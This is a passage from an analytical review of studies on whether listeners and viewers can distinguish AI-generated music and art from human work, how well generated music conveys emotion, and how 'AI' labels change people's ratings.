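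Viewers in Astral Codex Ten's test made a similar mistake when they took digital pictures for AI-generated work and Impressionist ones for human work. In a matched pair, both works share the misleading clue, so people can't use it to tell them apart.

Listeners can score poorly even when generated songs are matched with similar human-made ones. For *MIT Technology Review*, James O'Donnell generated a song in each of 12 genres, found similar songs by people, and quizzed the newsroom on which songs were AI. The average score was 46%, according to Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025), and people were wrong more often than right for a few genres, especially instrumental ones. Matching helps only if listeners can still hear a difference between the songs and know which song it suggests is AI.

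### Voices, words and other clues

In Figueiredo and colleagues' test, 140 listeners left 317 comments about the songs or their choices, most often about voices and then lyrics. One found the voices on a track robotic and could not hear the singer using techniques such as head voice (lighter) and chest voice (fuller). Another heard a noise at the end of each word that they recognised from AI-generated videos. A third found a song smoother because "I could hear the air in the microphone, in the p's and b's".

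Comments about vocals, sound and technical quality helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Listeners often mentioned lyrics too, but lyrics were not among the clues the team found useful. This may be because human songwriters also write clichés, and because Suno users can supply their own words. Reddit's Suno forum has a tag for songs with human-written lyrics. The 75% score on similar pairs with lyrics may therefore be due more to the singing than to the words.

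Roughness in a performance is an ambiguous clue, because a generator can produce an uneven vocal and a studio can polish a human one until it sounds artificial. One listener thought a track sounded like a live recording because the lead vocal was too quiet. Another called a song awkward because the singer's voice sometimes failed.

The clues also change as generators improve. *AI Music's Changing Fingerprints* (2026), a short unsigned article in ROMBO Magazine, reports that in early Suno songs the bass part often changed every time the instrument returned. This lack of long-range consistency, a flaw of the kind critics expect to find when they listen closely, has largely disappeared. The article says the remaining clues are in texture. In a song by the generated band The Velvet Sundown, for example, a strummed guitar begins to sound like a keyboard by the end of the chorus. In November 2026,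 Peachey still advised listeners to check the vocals, lyrics and instrumentals (*AI music can be difficult to detect*).

Software can use clues that listeners probably never notice. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, analysed music from ten generators and found three recurring kinds of flaw:

- **Harmony.** Some chords follow one another in ways that are unusual for the style.
- **Performance.** Some passages break the physical limits on what a player can do.
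- **Spectrum.** Regular patterns appear among the frequencies, left behind when a generator expands compressed audio into full sound.

A good musician might notice an odd chord or a guitar part that would take six fingers to play, but the patterns in the frequency spectrum are mainly useful to software. If software identifies a song as generated from those patterns alone, that does little to support critics who call the song hollow, because they are complaining about something people can hear.

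Software also has trouble with unfamiliar generators. Batra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Melody or Machine* that a leading detector had an F1 score of 97 out of 100 on a standard collection, about half of it real songs and half songs made with Suno and Udio, but only 53 on songs from another generator, Riffusion. F1 combines the share of generated songs a detector catches with how often it is right when it labels a song as generated. People who have learned what one generator sounds like may have the same problem with another.

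### Do musicians hear more?

Figueiredo and colleagues found that, in their main model, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer compared with people who had less than a year's experience. Listeners who knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, the musical experience alone would mean being right about 78% of the time, and knowing about the services alone would mean about 71%. The odds fell by about a quarter with each extra decade of age.

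Formal music education did not help in the same way. People with five to ten years of it appeared to do worse, but most of them had also played for years, so the two effects are hard to separate. The apparent disadvantage disappeared when the team left playing experience out of the model.

Listeners who spent longer on a pair were right somewhat more often, although the evidence for this is weak. Listeners spent an average of three minutes on each pair, and each song lasted between one and a half and four minutes, so many people must have answered without hearing both songs in full. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether generated songs stay coherent from beginning to end.

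Chang and Jing gave 71 music students, all in at least their third year of university, much less to judge from. Chang, a composer, trained a small AI model on the melodies of 16 of Chang's own vocal works and added rules to improve its phrasing and endings. The students heard 18 melodies, each 20 to 30 seconds long. Six came straight from the model, six came from the model but Chang had changed up to a fifth of the notes, and six were melodies Chang had written without the model. For each melody, the students chose among these three sources, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

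| Actual source | Called AI | Called a collaboration | Called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 31% | 36% | 32% |
| AI model, revised by Chang | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| Chang alone | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The students correctly identified the AI melodies slightly less often than they would have by guessing, and misjudged more than half of the human ones. This is consistent with the advantage that experienced players had in the other test, because the same virtual instrument played all 18 melodies, without singing, words or studio production, and so the students had none of the clues that Figueiredo's listeners found most useful. The experiment is closer to the Oregon concert, in which one pianist played Bach, EMI and Larson. It suggests that listeners may be unable to tell the source of a short melody from the melody alone, at least when the model imitates one composer and that composer has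 spent time correcting it, but it did not test commercial song generators.

Even so, the students preferred the human melodies, giving them an average of 4.25 out of 7, against 3.82 for the AI ones. They may have been responding to a difference without knowing that it indicated which melodies were AI-generated. But Chang's human melodies may also have been better tunes. Three experts who helped choose the melodies had also rated the human ones slightly higher, though not reliably so.

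The students' beliefs about who made a melody were linked to a larger difference in ratings. They rated melodies they thought were human about 0.8 points higher than those they thought were AI, after Chang and Jing allowed for the real source and the students' confidence. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports a similar link among 76 generated songs that people heard without being told who made them. Listeners tended to like songs more when they sounded more human, with a correlation of 0.78. Neither result shows whether people enjoy music more because they believe a person made it, or assume that a song they enjoy must be human.

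### Generated songs that beat real ones

Song Arena, a website where people compare songs, began as part of *SONICS* (2024), a project on detecting generated songs. Batra and colleagues later used a version of it to compare songs from several generators with real recordings. Visitors, mostly university students and people they knew, heard two songs without labels and voted for one. The votes produced Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. A gap between two ratings predicts how often one side should win:

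| Source of the songs | Elo rating | Predicted share of votes against a real song |
|---|---|---|
| Riffusion | 1106 | 60% |
| Udio | 1093 | 59% |
| Real songs | 1033 | – |
| Suno | 1014 | 47% |
| Suno, from the earlier SONICS collection | 902 | 32% |
| Udio, from the earlier SONICS collection | 887 | 30% |

It isn't clear what the voters were judging. *Melody or Machine* gives the question as "Which song sounds better overall?" in its main text and "Which song sounds more realistic?" in its appendix, with the same ratings in both. The difference matters because people can prefer a song they know is generated, whereas a win on realism would mean that Riffusion's songs matched people's idea of a real recording better than real recordings did. Batra and colleagues also don't report the number of votes, so readers can't tell whether a lead of 60 or 70 points is mostly noise.

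The lower half of the table shows how much the ratings depend on which songs are chosen. Both collections include songs from overlapping versions of Suno, but the ratings differ by 112 points. At that gap, the newer collection's Suno songs should win about two-thirds of the votes against the older ones. Batra and colleagues attribute much of their collection's improvement to more varied and detailed prompts. Better prompts can therefore make the same generator seem much closer to human musicians, just as Galler's skill made the picture test harder.

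### Listening without a comparison

All of these tests used songs from generators older than the best current ones. Figueiredo's most recent songs date from February 2025, and Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* notes that Suno had a more advanced model by the time the results appeared. Controlled listening tests of Suno's version 5 or later are hard to find. The older scores probably overstate how well people would identify the best current songs, particularly if they listen for robotic voices, but only new tests could show by how much.

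Outside an experiment, listeners also lack a matched pair of songs to compare, and that comparison may help. A song in a café or on a playlist usually follows one with a different singer, tempo and style. Figueiredo's team had thousands of songs to choose from and found that fewer than one pair in forty was similar enough to use. Everyone in these tests also knew that AI was the subject, while most people have no reason to wonder who made a song unless something about it bothers them.

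Generated songs are also much rarer in everyday listening than in a test where they make up half the music. Deezer said in November 2025 that they accounted for about 0.5% of streams on its service. At that rate, 1,000 songs would include five generated ones. A listener who judges both human and generated songs correctly 75% of the time would flag about four of those five as generated, along with about 249 human songs. Fewer than 2% of the songs she flagged would be generated, compared with 75% in an evenly balanced test. This may be why Peachey's guide also explains how to check whether the artist is real.

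## Does generated music convey emotion as well as human music does?

Listeners can say what emotion a piece of music expresses and whether it moved them, even if they can't tell who made it. Researchers can therefore test the complaint that generated music lacks feeling, but they have to decide which of the two to measure. *AI-Based Affective Music Generation Systems* (2023) distinguishes perceived emotion, which the music expresses, from induced emotion, which the listener feels. A listener may recognise a funeral march as sad without feeling sad. Researchers usually measure perceived emotion by asking people to name or rate the emotion in the music, and induced emotion by asking people about their own feelings or recording bodily changes such as sweating. A critic could still fairly call a generated song soulless if it sounded sad to everyone but nobody was moved by it, even though it would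 pass a test of perceived emotion.

### Rage, ecstasy, grief and terror

Qi, Song and Yu (2026), in *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, tested how well listeners recognize emotion in music. They recruited 300 education students at a vocational college in Sichuan, China, and got valid answers from 283, none of whom had formal music training. The students heard 30-second instrumental pieces without knowing who or what had made them. For each piece, they chose the strongest emotion from eight options taken from psychologist Robert Plutchik's "wheel of emotions". Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

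The team used Suno V3, released in 2024, to generate 80 orchestral pieces and kept 16, four for each of four emotions. The 16 human pieces were mostly classical works by famous composers, such as Chopin's "Revolutionary" étude for rage, with some film music, including Bernard Herrmann's score for *Psycho*. Music students and staff helped the team pick the human pieces, and the team kept only those that at least 90% of a separate group of 30 students did not know.

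| Intended emotion | Human pieces recognised | Generated pieces recognised | Gap in points | Most common wrong answer for generated pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rage | 78% | 53% | 25 | Terror (19%) |
| Ecstasy | 64% | 42% | 22 | Vigilance (23%) |
| Terror | 64% | 47% | 17 | Rage (19%) |
| Grief | 92% | 88% | 4 | Loathing (7%) |

The students recognised all four emotions in the generated music far more often than they would have by guessing, but they did better with the human music. The gap for grief was small enough to be due to chance. Qi and colleagues suggest that generators convey high-energy emotions less well because these need rapid changes and strong contrasts.

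The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks in the table, because the gap between human and generated music can't be large when nearly everyone answers correctly. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were about 3.2 times as high for human music as for generated music for rage, 2.4 times for ecstasy, 2.0 times for terror and 1.6 times for grief. Only the advantage for rage was reliably larger than the one for grief. Grief was also hard to confuse with any of the other eight options, since the team had asked Suno for slow music in a minor key, which few people would call rage or ecstasy.

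A pre-test gives more reason to doubt the size of the gaps. At least 80% of thirty other students chose the intended emotion for each of the 16 generated pieces. In the main test, only 42% to 53% of listeners did so for rage, ecstasy and terror. Recognition of the same music therefore fell by at least 27 points, more than any gap between human and generated music. This may be partly because the team joined the four pieces for each emotion into one track. Their statistics are consistent with each person giving one answer per track. If so, the experiment compared only two tracks for each emotion, and one unconvincing piece could have lowered recognition of a whole track.

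Other researchers have found that generators convey high-energy emotions better than low-energy ones. In *Almoclips* (Go, Han and colleagues, 2025), 111 people rated 991 clips generated by six systems, including later versions of Suno and Udio, for how pleasant and how energetic they sounded. Energetic emotions such as excitement and anger came across more accurately than calm or gloom. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026), a review of 18 listening studies, describes a small experiment by Gao and colleagues in which listeners also recognised "energetic" more accurately than "peaceful" or "sluggish".

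These results may be compatible with those of Qi and colleagues. Go's listeners could tell how energetic the music was meant to be more clearly than they could tell how pleasant it was meant to be. With Suno and Udio, their ratings of music meant to sound happy or excited largely overlapped with their ratings of music meant to sound angry or scared. A listener who hears only that a piece is energetic can place it correctly on an energy scale but may still confuse ecstasy with vigilance. Go's listeners also had trouble distinguishing sad music from calm music, both of which are low in energy, but Qi's students never had to make that distinction.

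Go and colleagues also found that music from every system sounded more neutral than the emotion named in the prompt. They included no human music, so this could be a limit of ten-second instrumental clips in general. Qi and colleagues did compare human and generated music, asking students whether the ecstasy pieces expressed ecstasy, joy or serenity. Students answered "serenity" 1% of the time for the human music and 26% for the generated music. This is some of the best evidence that generated music expresses emotion less intensely, although it again involves only four pieces from each source.

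### What listeners say they feel

*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) compared 152 people's responses to music by Suno and by a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company. The researchers gave both the same two briefs, one for calm music and one for upbeat music, and used Suno's first result for each brief, unedited. Participants heard all four one-minute instrumentals, rated how strongly they themselves felt various emotions, and said which track in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the intended mood.

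Overall, people slightly preferred the generated tracks (51% of choices, against 43% for the human ones), but thought the human tracks conveyed the mood better (59% against 34%). These totals include people whom the researchers had told, correctly or incorrectly, which tracks were AI-generated. The answers of the 51 people who got no labels are more useful here:

| | Preferred the generated track | Thought the generated track conveyed the mood better |
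|---|---|---|
| Calm pair | 69% | 51% |
| Upbeat pair | 39% | 12% |

Without labels, the human music conveyed the mood better only in the upbeat pair. People also felt more "energetic, lively" after the human upbeat track than after the generated one, but there was no reliable difference in how "relaxed, peaceful" they felt after the two calm tracks. *The application of AI-assisted music therapy tools in mental health interventions* cites similar evidence that relaxation music composed by an algorithm can relax people about as well as human music.

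The calm result counts against the claim that listeners can feel the absence of a person. About four in five of the unlabelled group thought the human calm track was the AI one, and 32 of the 34 people who preferred the generated calm track believed a human had made it. But 13 of the 20 who preferred the generated upbeat track said the human one conveyed the mood better. A song can therefore win a blind preference test, like those on Song Arena, without conveying emotion better than its competitor.

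The study used one track from each source per mood, so the results could easily depend on particular musical choices. The human upbeat track ran at an estimated 105 beats per minute and the generated one at 91, which might by itself explain why people felt livelier after the human one. Ray Chaudhuri also worked for Myndstream at the time, although Lecamwasam collected and analysed the data independently. MIT Media Lab's summary, *what listeners feel vs what they say*, describes the human pieces as more effective at eliciting the intended emotions. This overstates the result for the calm pair, since the two tracks produced similar feelings.

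Bao, Lyu and colleagues, in *How Generative Music Affects the ISO Principle-Based Emotion-Focused Therapy*, got mixed results. They made 18 people sad with a film clip and then played them piano music. Positive generated music raised their mood by an average of 4.0 points on the rating scale, compared with 2.5 for positive human music. Negative human music raised it by 2.6 points, compared with 1.0 for negative generated music. But the film had lowered mood by 3.2 points before the negative human music and by only 2.0 before the negative generated music, so people had further to recover when they heard the human music.

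### Why wider pupils are hard to interpret

Bodily measures may avoid the problem of people misreporting their feelings. Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, used them to study soundtracks. They divided 88 people into three groups and showed them 14 short videos, including a wildlife documentary, a film trailer and an ice cream advertisement. One group heard human-composed film music. The other two heard music from the generator Stable Audio, which the team prompted with detailed descriptions of content and style for one group and only with ratings of each video's emotion for the other.

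| Average | Human music | Generated, detailed prompts | Generated, emotion ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 4.20 mm | 4.37 mm | 4.31 mm |
| Arousal, from 1 to 9 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Pleasantness, from 1 to 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Familiarity, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Fit with the video, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Both groups that heard generated music had wider pupils and reported higher arousal, meaning they felt more stirred up. The generated music may have affected them more strongly. *The Eye is Listening* (Gingras, Marin and colleagues, 2015) found that people's pupils widened more during piano trios that other listeners had rated as arousing or tense.

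Pupils also widen when people concentrate, for example on a complicated sentence. According to *Musical and Bodily Predictors of Mental Effort in String Quartet Music*, pupil size closely follows the release of norepinephrine, a brain chemical that regulates attention and arousal. Fišer and colleagues favour the effort explanation because people found the generated music less familiar and may have had to work harder to follow it. But *Rapid Brain Responses to Familiar vs. Unfamiliar Music* (Jagiello, Pomper and colleagues, 2019) found that people's pupils began to widen more often within a third of a second of hearing a favourite song than an unfamiliar one. Pupils also widen at surprising moments in music, according to *Pupillary dilation response reflects surprising moments in music* (Liao, Yoneya and colleagues, 2018).

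Skin resistance, the other bodily measure, does not settle the question. It falls when people are aroused, but the group with the widest pupils had the highest resistance, which suggests that they were the least aroused.

The pupil difference may not even come from the music. Gingras and colleagues measured each person's pupils just before every excerpt and used that as a baseline. Fišer and colleagues report no such correction, and they compared different people. If pupil size normally varies between people by about half a millimetre, two random groups of 29 would differ by 0.13 mm or more about a third of the time, whatever they were listening to. The team's significance tests also appear to treat the 14 measurements from each person as if they came from 14 people, which makes chance differences look too convincing. (He and Sun list the experiment as one in which everyone heard all three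 kinds of soundtrack. That would have removed the baseline problem, but it is a mistake.)

The similar pleasantness ratings suggest that the generated music did not make the videos noticeably more or less enjoyable. Arousal alone is a poor measure of whether music moves people, because even a car alarm can raise arousal without moving anyone.

### Is it the music, the prompt or the recording?

He and Sun conclude that generated music can carry the usual signals of basic emotions and sometimes produce measurable reactions. In their view, the evidence shows neither that it can't move people nor that it moves them as much as human music does. They warn that comparisons of different pieces mix up the effect of AI with differences in composition, performance and sound quality. (Telling people that a machine composed the music can change their ratings too, but that is a separate effect.)

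Weak prompts may explain part of the human advantage. In Fišer's experiment, detailed prompts produced music that fitted the videos better than the human tracks did, while prompts based only on emotion ratings produced the worst average fit. But the two kinds of prompt led to similar arousal and pleasantness, so better prompts did not clearly produce stronger feelings. The team took the human music from a database of existing film music, and a composer who had watched the videos might have done much better.

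Qi and colleagues' prompts may have put Suno at a disadvantage. They say they inserted the name of the target emotion into a standard sentence, but elsewhere they list the emotions as "intense rage, fear, joy, and grief". If they asked for joy and then counted only "ecstasy" as correct, a milder piece was a reasonable response to the prompt.

Differences in performance and recording probably also matter. Three of Qi's four human rage pieces were for solo piano, while Suno had to imitate an orchestra. Listeners might also find a synthetic orchestra stiff, as reviewers found the playing on EMI's first album. Go and colleagues found that music from Suno and Udio sounded more pleasant than intended and music from four open systems less so. They suggest better audio quality may be one reason. To separate composition from performance, researchers could have the same musicians play generated and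 human scores, as one pianist did at the Oregon concert.

The way researchers choose the music also biases the comparison. Qi and colleagues compared Suno's music with that of some of the most admired composers in history, and the human music did better. Bao and colleagues had 115 people pick the most effective generated pieces but chose most of the human ones at random, and generated music did better in the positive condition. Neither result shows how an ordinary generated piece compares with an ordinary human one. The three experiments that compared generated with human music and reported the generator's version or test date all used 2024 systems, so they may underestimate current ones.

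These experiments also left out singing, mainly to keep lyrics from revealing the emotion, so they can't test Dan Cohen's doubt that a generator could match "Jolene". He and Sun describe one experiment that included voices, in which Chen and Collins played Japanese pop to 101 people, with and without vocals. The listeners had difficulty telling which excerpts were generated, but judged the human ones more emotionally intense. The human and generated excerpts were different pieces, so stronger songs or better recordings could also explain the difference.

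## Does the emptiness lie in the work or in knowing that a machine made it?

A label experiment that uses a single work measures how much the stated source changes people's ratings, but not whether generated work is also worse. To find that out, researchers need both human and generated works, each with a "human" label for some people and an "AI" label for others. These invented ratings out of 7 are one possible result:

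| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Generated work | 4.7 | 4.3 |

In this example, people rate generated work 0.3 points lower whatever its label, and the "AI" label lowers any work's rating by another 0.4 points. A critic who always knows the source compares human work at 5.0 with generated work at 4.3, and can't tell how much of the 0.7-point gap comes from the works themselves. Many label experiments use only human works or only generated ones, so they measure the effect of the label but not the difference between human and generated work.

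The gap in ratings between AI-labelled and human-labelled art can also come partly from people rating human work more highly after seeing AI work. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) showed two paintings to each of 709 people, a representative sample of Americans. People judged the first painting less creative, less valuable and quicker to make if it had an AI label. The second painting always had a human label, and people found it more creative if it followed an AI-labelled painting than if it followed a human-labelled one.

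### Label effects across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, did this for experiments on visual art from January 2017 to September 2024, sorting the results by what people had judged:

| Kind of judgment | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of knowing that AI was involved |
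|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Negative, small |
| Emotion and value, such as beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Negative, small |
| Meaning, such as intent, skill and profundity | 26 | 49 | Negative, moderate |

*Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) presents the most surprising result, on perception, as evidence that the label changes how viewers process colour and brightness. But that result rests on only six studies, and someone who dislikes a picture may rate it as less vivid without seeing duller colours. Asking people to match a colour in the picture to a sample would better test what they see.

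The effects also vary a lot around these averages. According to Dolan, older participants reacted more strongly against AI labels than younger ones, and online experiments produced stronger effects than laboratories or galleries. When people thought AI had made the pictures, abstract ones lost more meaning, while pictures of recognisable things lost more emotional connection. De Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art, and compares it with early resistance to photography. That may be right, but an age difference measured at one time can't show whether today's young people will keep their views.

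Many of the experiments also described AI as an independent artist, which isn't how most artists use it. De Rooij suspects that this description made people think of machines replacing humans, so they reacted more strongly than they would have to a realistic one.

### First impressions and second thoughts

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, tested whether the label matters more at first sight or on reflection. They made 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and showed them beside human paintings to more than 240 people, who had to pick out the generated ones. They kept 94 that people could not reliably identify as generated. Every painting in the main experiments was generated, and only the labels varied.

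In the first experiment, 65 people saw paintings in pairs, one labelled "human-created" and the other "AI-generated". They rated their liking for the same paintings at 5.29 out of 7 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label (d = 0.42). The participants were mostly young adults in a laboratory, for whom we would expect a weaker effect based on de Rooij's results.

The second experiment divided 126 students into two groups. Before each painting, everyone clicked a button to confirm its label. Students in the quick group also had to remember a four-digit number. They saw the painting for 500 milliseconds, then rated it within 2.5 seconds. The team told them to trust their first impression. Students in the reflective group had no number to remember and looked at each painting for at least five seconds. The team told them to "actively consider the intended creative meaning" before rating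 it.

A third experiment, with 127 people, tested whether a short text would help. Everyone looked at each painting for at least five seconds, and one group also read about 30 words on it. One text described a figure alone in a snowy forest, said that the greys and bright flecks "may evoke stillness or longing", and invited viewers to notice the marks. GPT-4 wrote the texts, and the team edited them to remove any hint of who or what had made the paintings.

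| Viewing conditions | "Human" label | "AI" label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second, with a number to remember | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 |
| At least five seconds, thinking about meaning | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 |
| At least five seconds, no text | 5.17 | 4.77 | 0.40 |
| At least five seconds, with a short text | 5.41 | 5.29 | 0.12 |

(The gaps come from unrounded averages.)

Critics often describe generated art as pleasing at first and disappointing on reflection. In the second experiment, paintings labeled as AI-made followed that pattern, scoring about half a point lower in the reflective group. The same paintings labeled as human-made scored only 0.15 points lower, which could be due to chance. So a work can feel emptier on reflection even when the work itself is no different. This weakens the testimony of anyone who knew the source beforehand, including Sacasas and the reviewer who called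 "Walk My Walk" soulless. But knowing that a machine made a work doesn't always spoil it, as Hofstadter found with EMI's mazurka.

The experiment doesn't prove those critics wrong. Wang and colleagues used no human paintings in the main experiments, so they can't say whether good human work would have gained from reflection when the generated work only held steady. Five seconds is also a short time to reflect on a painting. And the label influenced ratings less than subject matter did. In the second experiment, people preferred paintings of recognisable things to abstract ones by 0.54 points, about twice the average drop in ratings caused by the AI label.

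Viewing time, mental load and instructions all changed at once, so it is also unclear which of them widened the gap. Students who were busy with a number may have paid less attention to the label, regardless of when a label normally takes effect. Asking people to consider the "intended" meaning may also have reminded them that an AI model has no intentions in the usual sense.

Other results narrow the possible explanations a little. The quick group preferred recognisable subjects about as strongly as the reflective group did, so it wasn't simply rating at random. The instruction to look for meaning may not have mattered much, since the gap was nearly as large in the third experiment, where people without a text apparently received no such instruction. But the two experiments used different people and paintings. To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to vary time, load and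 instructions independently, which would take eight groups.

The short texts raised ratings of AI-labelled paintings by about half a point and of human-labelled ones by about a quarter. Wang and colleagues think that viewers give up on finding a meaning when they believe no one intended one, and that the texts helped them find one. The researchers didn't measure whether viewers perceived any intention, so this is a guess. The texts may also have distracted people from the label. If this explanation is right, viewers missed having something to think about more than they missed an artist, because the texts never mentioned one.

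### Labels on music

The evidence for music is more mixed. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* cites earlier experiments in which the stated composer made no consistent difference to ratings of string quartets or contemporary pop. But musicians who play traditional Irish music showed signs of bias against tunes they believed were AI-composed.

Genre may explain some of this. Shank and colleagues played people excerpts by human composers and varied the stated composer. According to He and Sun, an AI label lowered liking for classical music but did not consistently do so for electronic music. Listeners may already expect machines to be involved in electronic music, so they learn little from the label, whereas an AI label on a piano sonata conflicts with what they think they are hearing.

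*Perception of AI-Generated Music* had 178 listeners each rate 18 instrumental excerpts, all generated with Suno or Stable Audio. One group was told that AI had composed the music, and another that it came from film soundtracks. A third group was told that some pieces were by people and some by AI, and had to guess which were which.

Listeners rated their liking of the excerpts at 3.18 out of 5 when the music was labelled "soundtracks", 2.88 when it was labelled AI music and 2.87 when they had to guess the source. Those who had to guess therefore rated it about as low as those told it was AI. The "soundtrack" label may have raised ratings, perhaps because people associate film music with films they enjoyed. It also only implies a human composer, so this is a less direct test than a plain "human" label.

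The researchers conclude that listeners' attitudes to AI largely explain the difference, because the effect of the label stopped being statistically significant when they adjusted for attitudes and other personal traits. But the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups shrank only from about 0.28 points to 0.21, and the margin of error for the smaller figure just included zero. Random assignment should also have made attitudes similar in each group, and the team measured them after the music, when the labels could already have affected them. The label probably still had some effect, though the choice of generator had a larger one, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

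*Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) also varied what listeners believed about the maker's character. The researchers played three songs in Norwegian to 400 English speakers who didn't know the language. People had written the songs, but half the listeners read that the makers were human musicians and half that they were AI models. Each listener read one description of good behaviour, one of bad and one neutral. The bad human musician, for example, had bullied young artists who came for help.

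The AI label made no reliable difference to how much listeners liked the songs, how moved they felt or how beautiful they found the music. The bad descriptions did, lowering liking by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the neutral ones. Bad behaviour by an AI model lowered ratings about as much as bad behaviour by a person. The researchers acknowledge that reading something unpleasant may simply have put listeners in a worse mood.

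The lack of a clear AI effect is weaker evidence than it seems. With neutral descriptions, AI-labelled songs scored about 4 points lower for liking and slightly lower on every other positive measure. For liking, the data are compatible with anything from 10 points lower to 2 points higher. Each listener heard songs attributed only to humans or only to AI, and Fleckenstein and colleagues note that Shank's team found stronger effects when the same people encountered both. Some listeners may also have thought of the AI's human developers. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri did play labelled human and AI-generated tracks to the same people, and neither correct nor incorrect labels reliably changed which tracks listeners thought conveyed a mood better.

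Liking may be the wrong measure if the complaint is emptiness. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) asked whether people imagined a story while they listened. They played eight one-minute piano pieces to 300 people. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketelbey, and a generator modeled the other four on those pieces. The researchers labeled each piece "Composer: Human" for some listeners and "Composer: AI" for others.

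Listeners imagined a story 57% of the time when the music was labelled "Human" and 50% when it was labelled "AI". They also rated the experience as slightly less engaging under the AI label. Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the music made no reliable difference, though with so few pieces, the study could have missed a modest one. The label's effect was modest, since people still imagined a story half the time when they believed the music was AI-composed.

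Wu and Holmes suggest that people hear less attempt to communicate in music they think is by AI. Listeners gave AI-labelled pieces lower scores for expressing an intention, and those scores predicted whether they imagined a story. But imagining a vivid story may also lead listeners to conclude that the music was meant to express something.

### Do people decide that work they like must be human?

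Label experiments show that what people believe about a work's maker can affect how much they like it. Liking a picture may also lead people to decide that a person made it. Chen and colleagues looked for a link between liking and beliefs about the maker in the answers to Astral Codex Ten's 50-picture test, where nobody saw a label.

The analysis covered the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and said whether it was human or AI. People called their own favourite human 77% of the time, while others called the same pictures human 55% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the difference was 22 percentage points. It was almost the same for generated favourites as for human ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures. Even for *Ancient Gate*, the picture that Ilzo criticised in detail, 22% of the people who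 chose it as their favourite called it human, compared with 9% of everyone else.

Chen and colleagues describe four possible explanations:

- **Belief affects liking.** People enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it. In this test, they named a favourite only after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen from those they had already called human.
- **Liking affects belief.** People treat their own response as evidence. If a picture moves them, they reason that someone with feelings must have made it.
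- **Something else affects both.** A viewer may recognise a painting, or sense a purpose in it, and therefore both like it and call it human.
- **People try to be consistent.** Having given one answer, they give a second that fits it.

Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the link was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before. A general fondness for certain styles can't be either, because most of the link remained when Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human. A sense of purpose is harder to rule out, because a generated picture can also seem purposeful.

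The link between belief and liking was strongest, at 25 points, among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, as one would expect if belief affects liking. But it was still 17 points among those with the highest opinion. They have less obvious reason to rate a picture lower because it was generated, so their answers fit the idea that liking affects belief, although some of them may value human authorship.

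An experiment on poetry by Porter and Machery helps show whether people judge a work's quality before they form a belief about who made it. Participants read ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5. One group of 230 people rated each poem before saying whether a person or an AI program had written it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that each extra point for quality, on a seven-point scale, raised the chance of a "human" answer by 11.5 percentage points. The quality ratings were poor evidence of human authorship, since the AI poems averaged 5.3 and the human ones 4.2.

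Even without labels, people may have suspected who or what wrote the poem before they rated it, especially since the consent page said the study was about authorship. Other participants in the same experiment saw labels, and they rated poems 0.81 points higher when the label named a human poet instead of an AI program. Participants without labels rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI. The similar differences suggest that private beliefs may work like labels, but they don't prove it, and a famous poet's name may add something that the word "human" would not.

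To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change how much people like a work without changing the work. They could play pleasant background music to put viewers in a good mood, then remind half of them that the music may be making the pictures seem better. If people use their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and calling it human. If they like a picture more because they already believe a human made it, the reminder should make little difference. Chen and colleagues propose a test of this kind, but warn that the reminder might also change how people look at the pictures.

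If people do use their pleasure as evidence of who made a picture, seeing good AI art might not change their opinion of it. Someone who dislikes AI art would take a dull generated picture for AI art and an excellent one for human work. In the 50-picture test, 37% of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art had a favourite that was generated but that they believed a person had made. Outside a test, nobody tells them the answer, so they could go on admiring generated pictures while sincerely reporting that every AI picture they had seen was empty.

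### Is the label effect a prejudice?

Whether a label effect is a prejudice depends on what people are judging. Suppose a hand-knitted jumper and a factory copy are identical stitch for stitch. Someone who learns which is which may reasonably treasure the hand-knitted one more, because a person spent weeks on it, but would be wrong to call the factory copy less warm.

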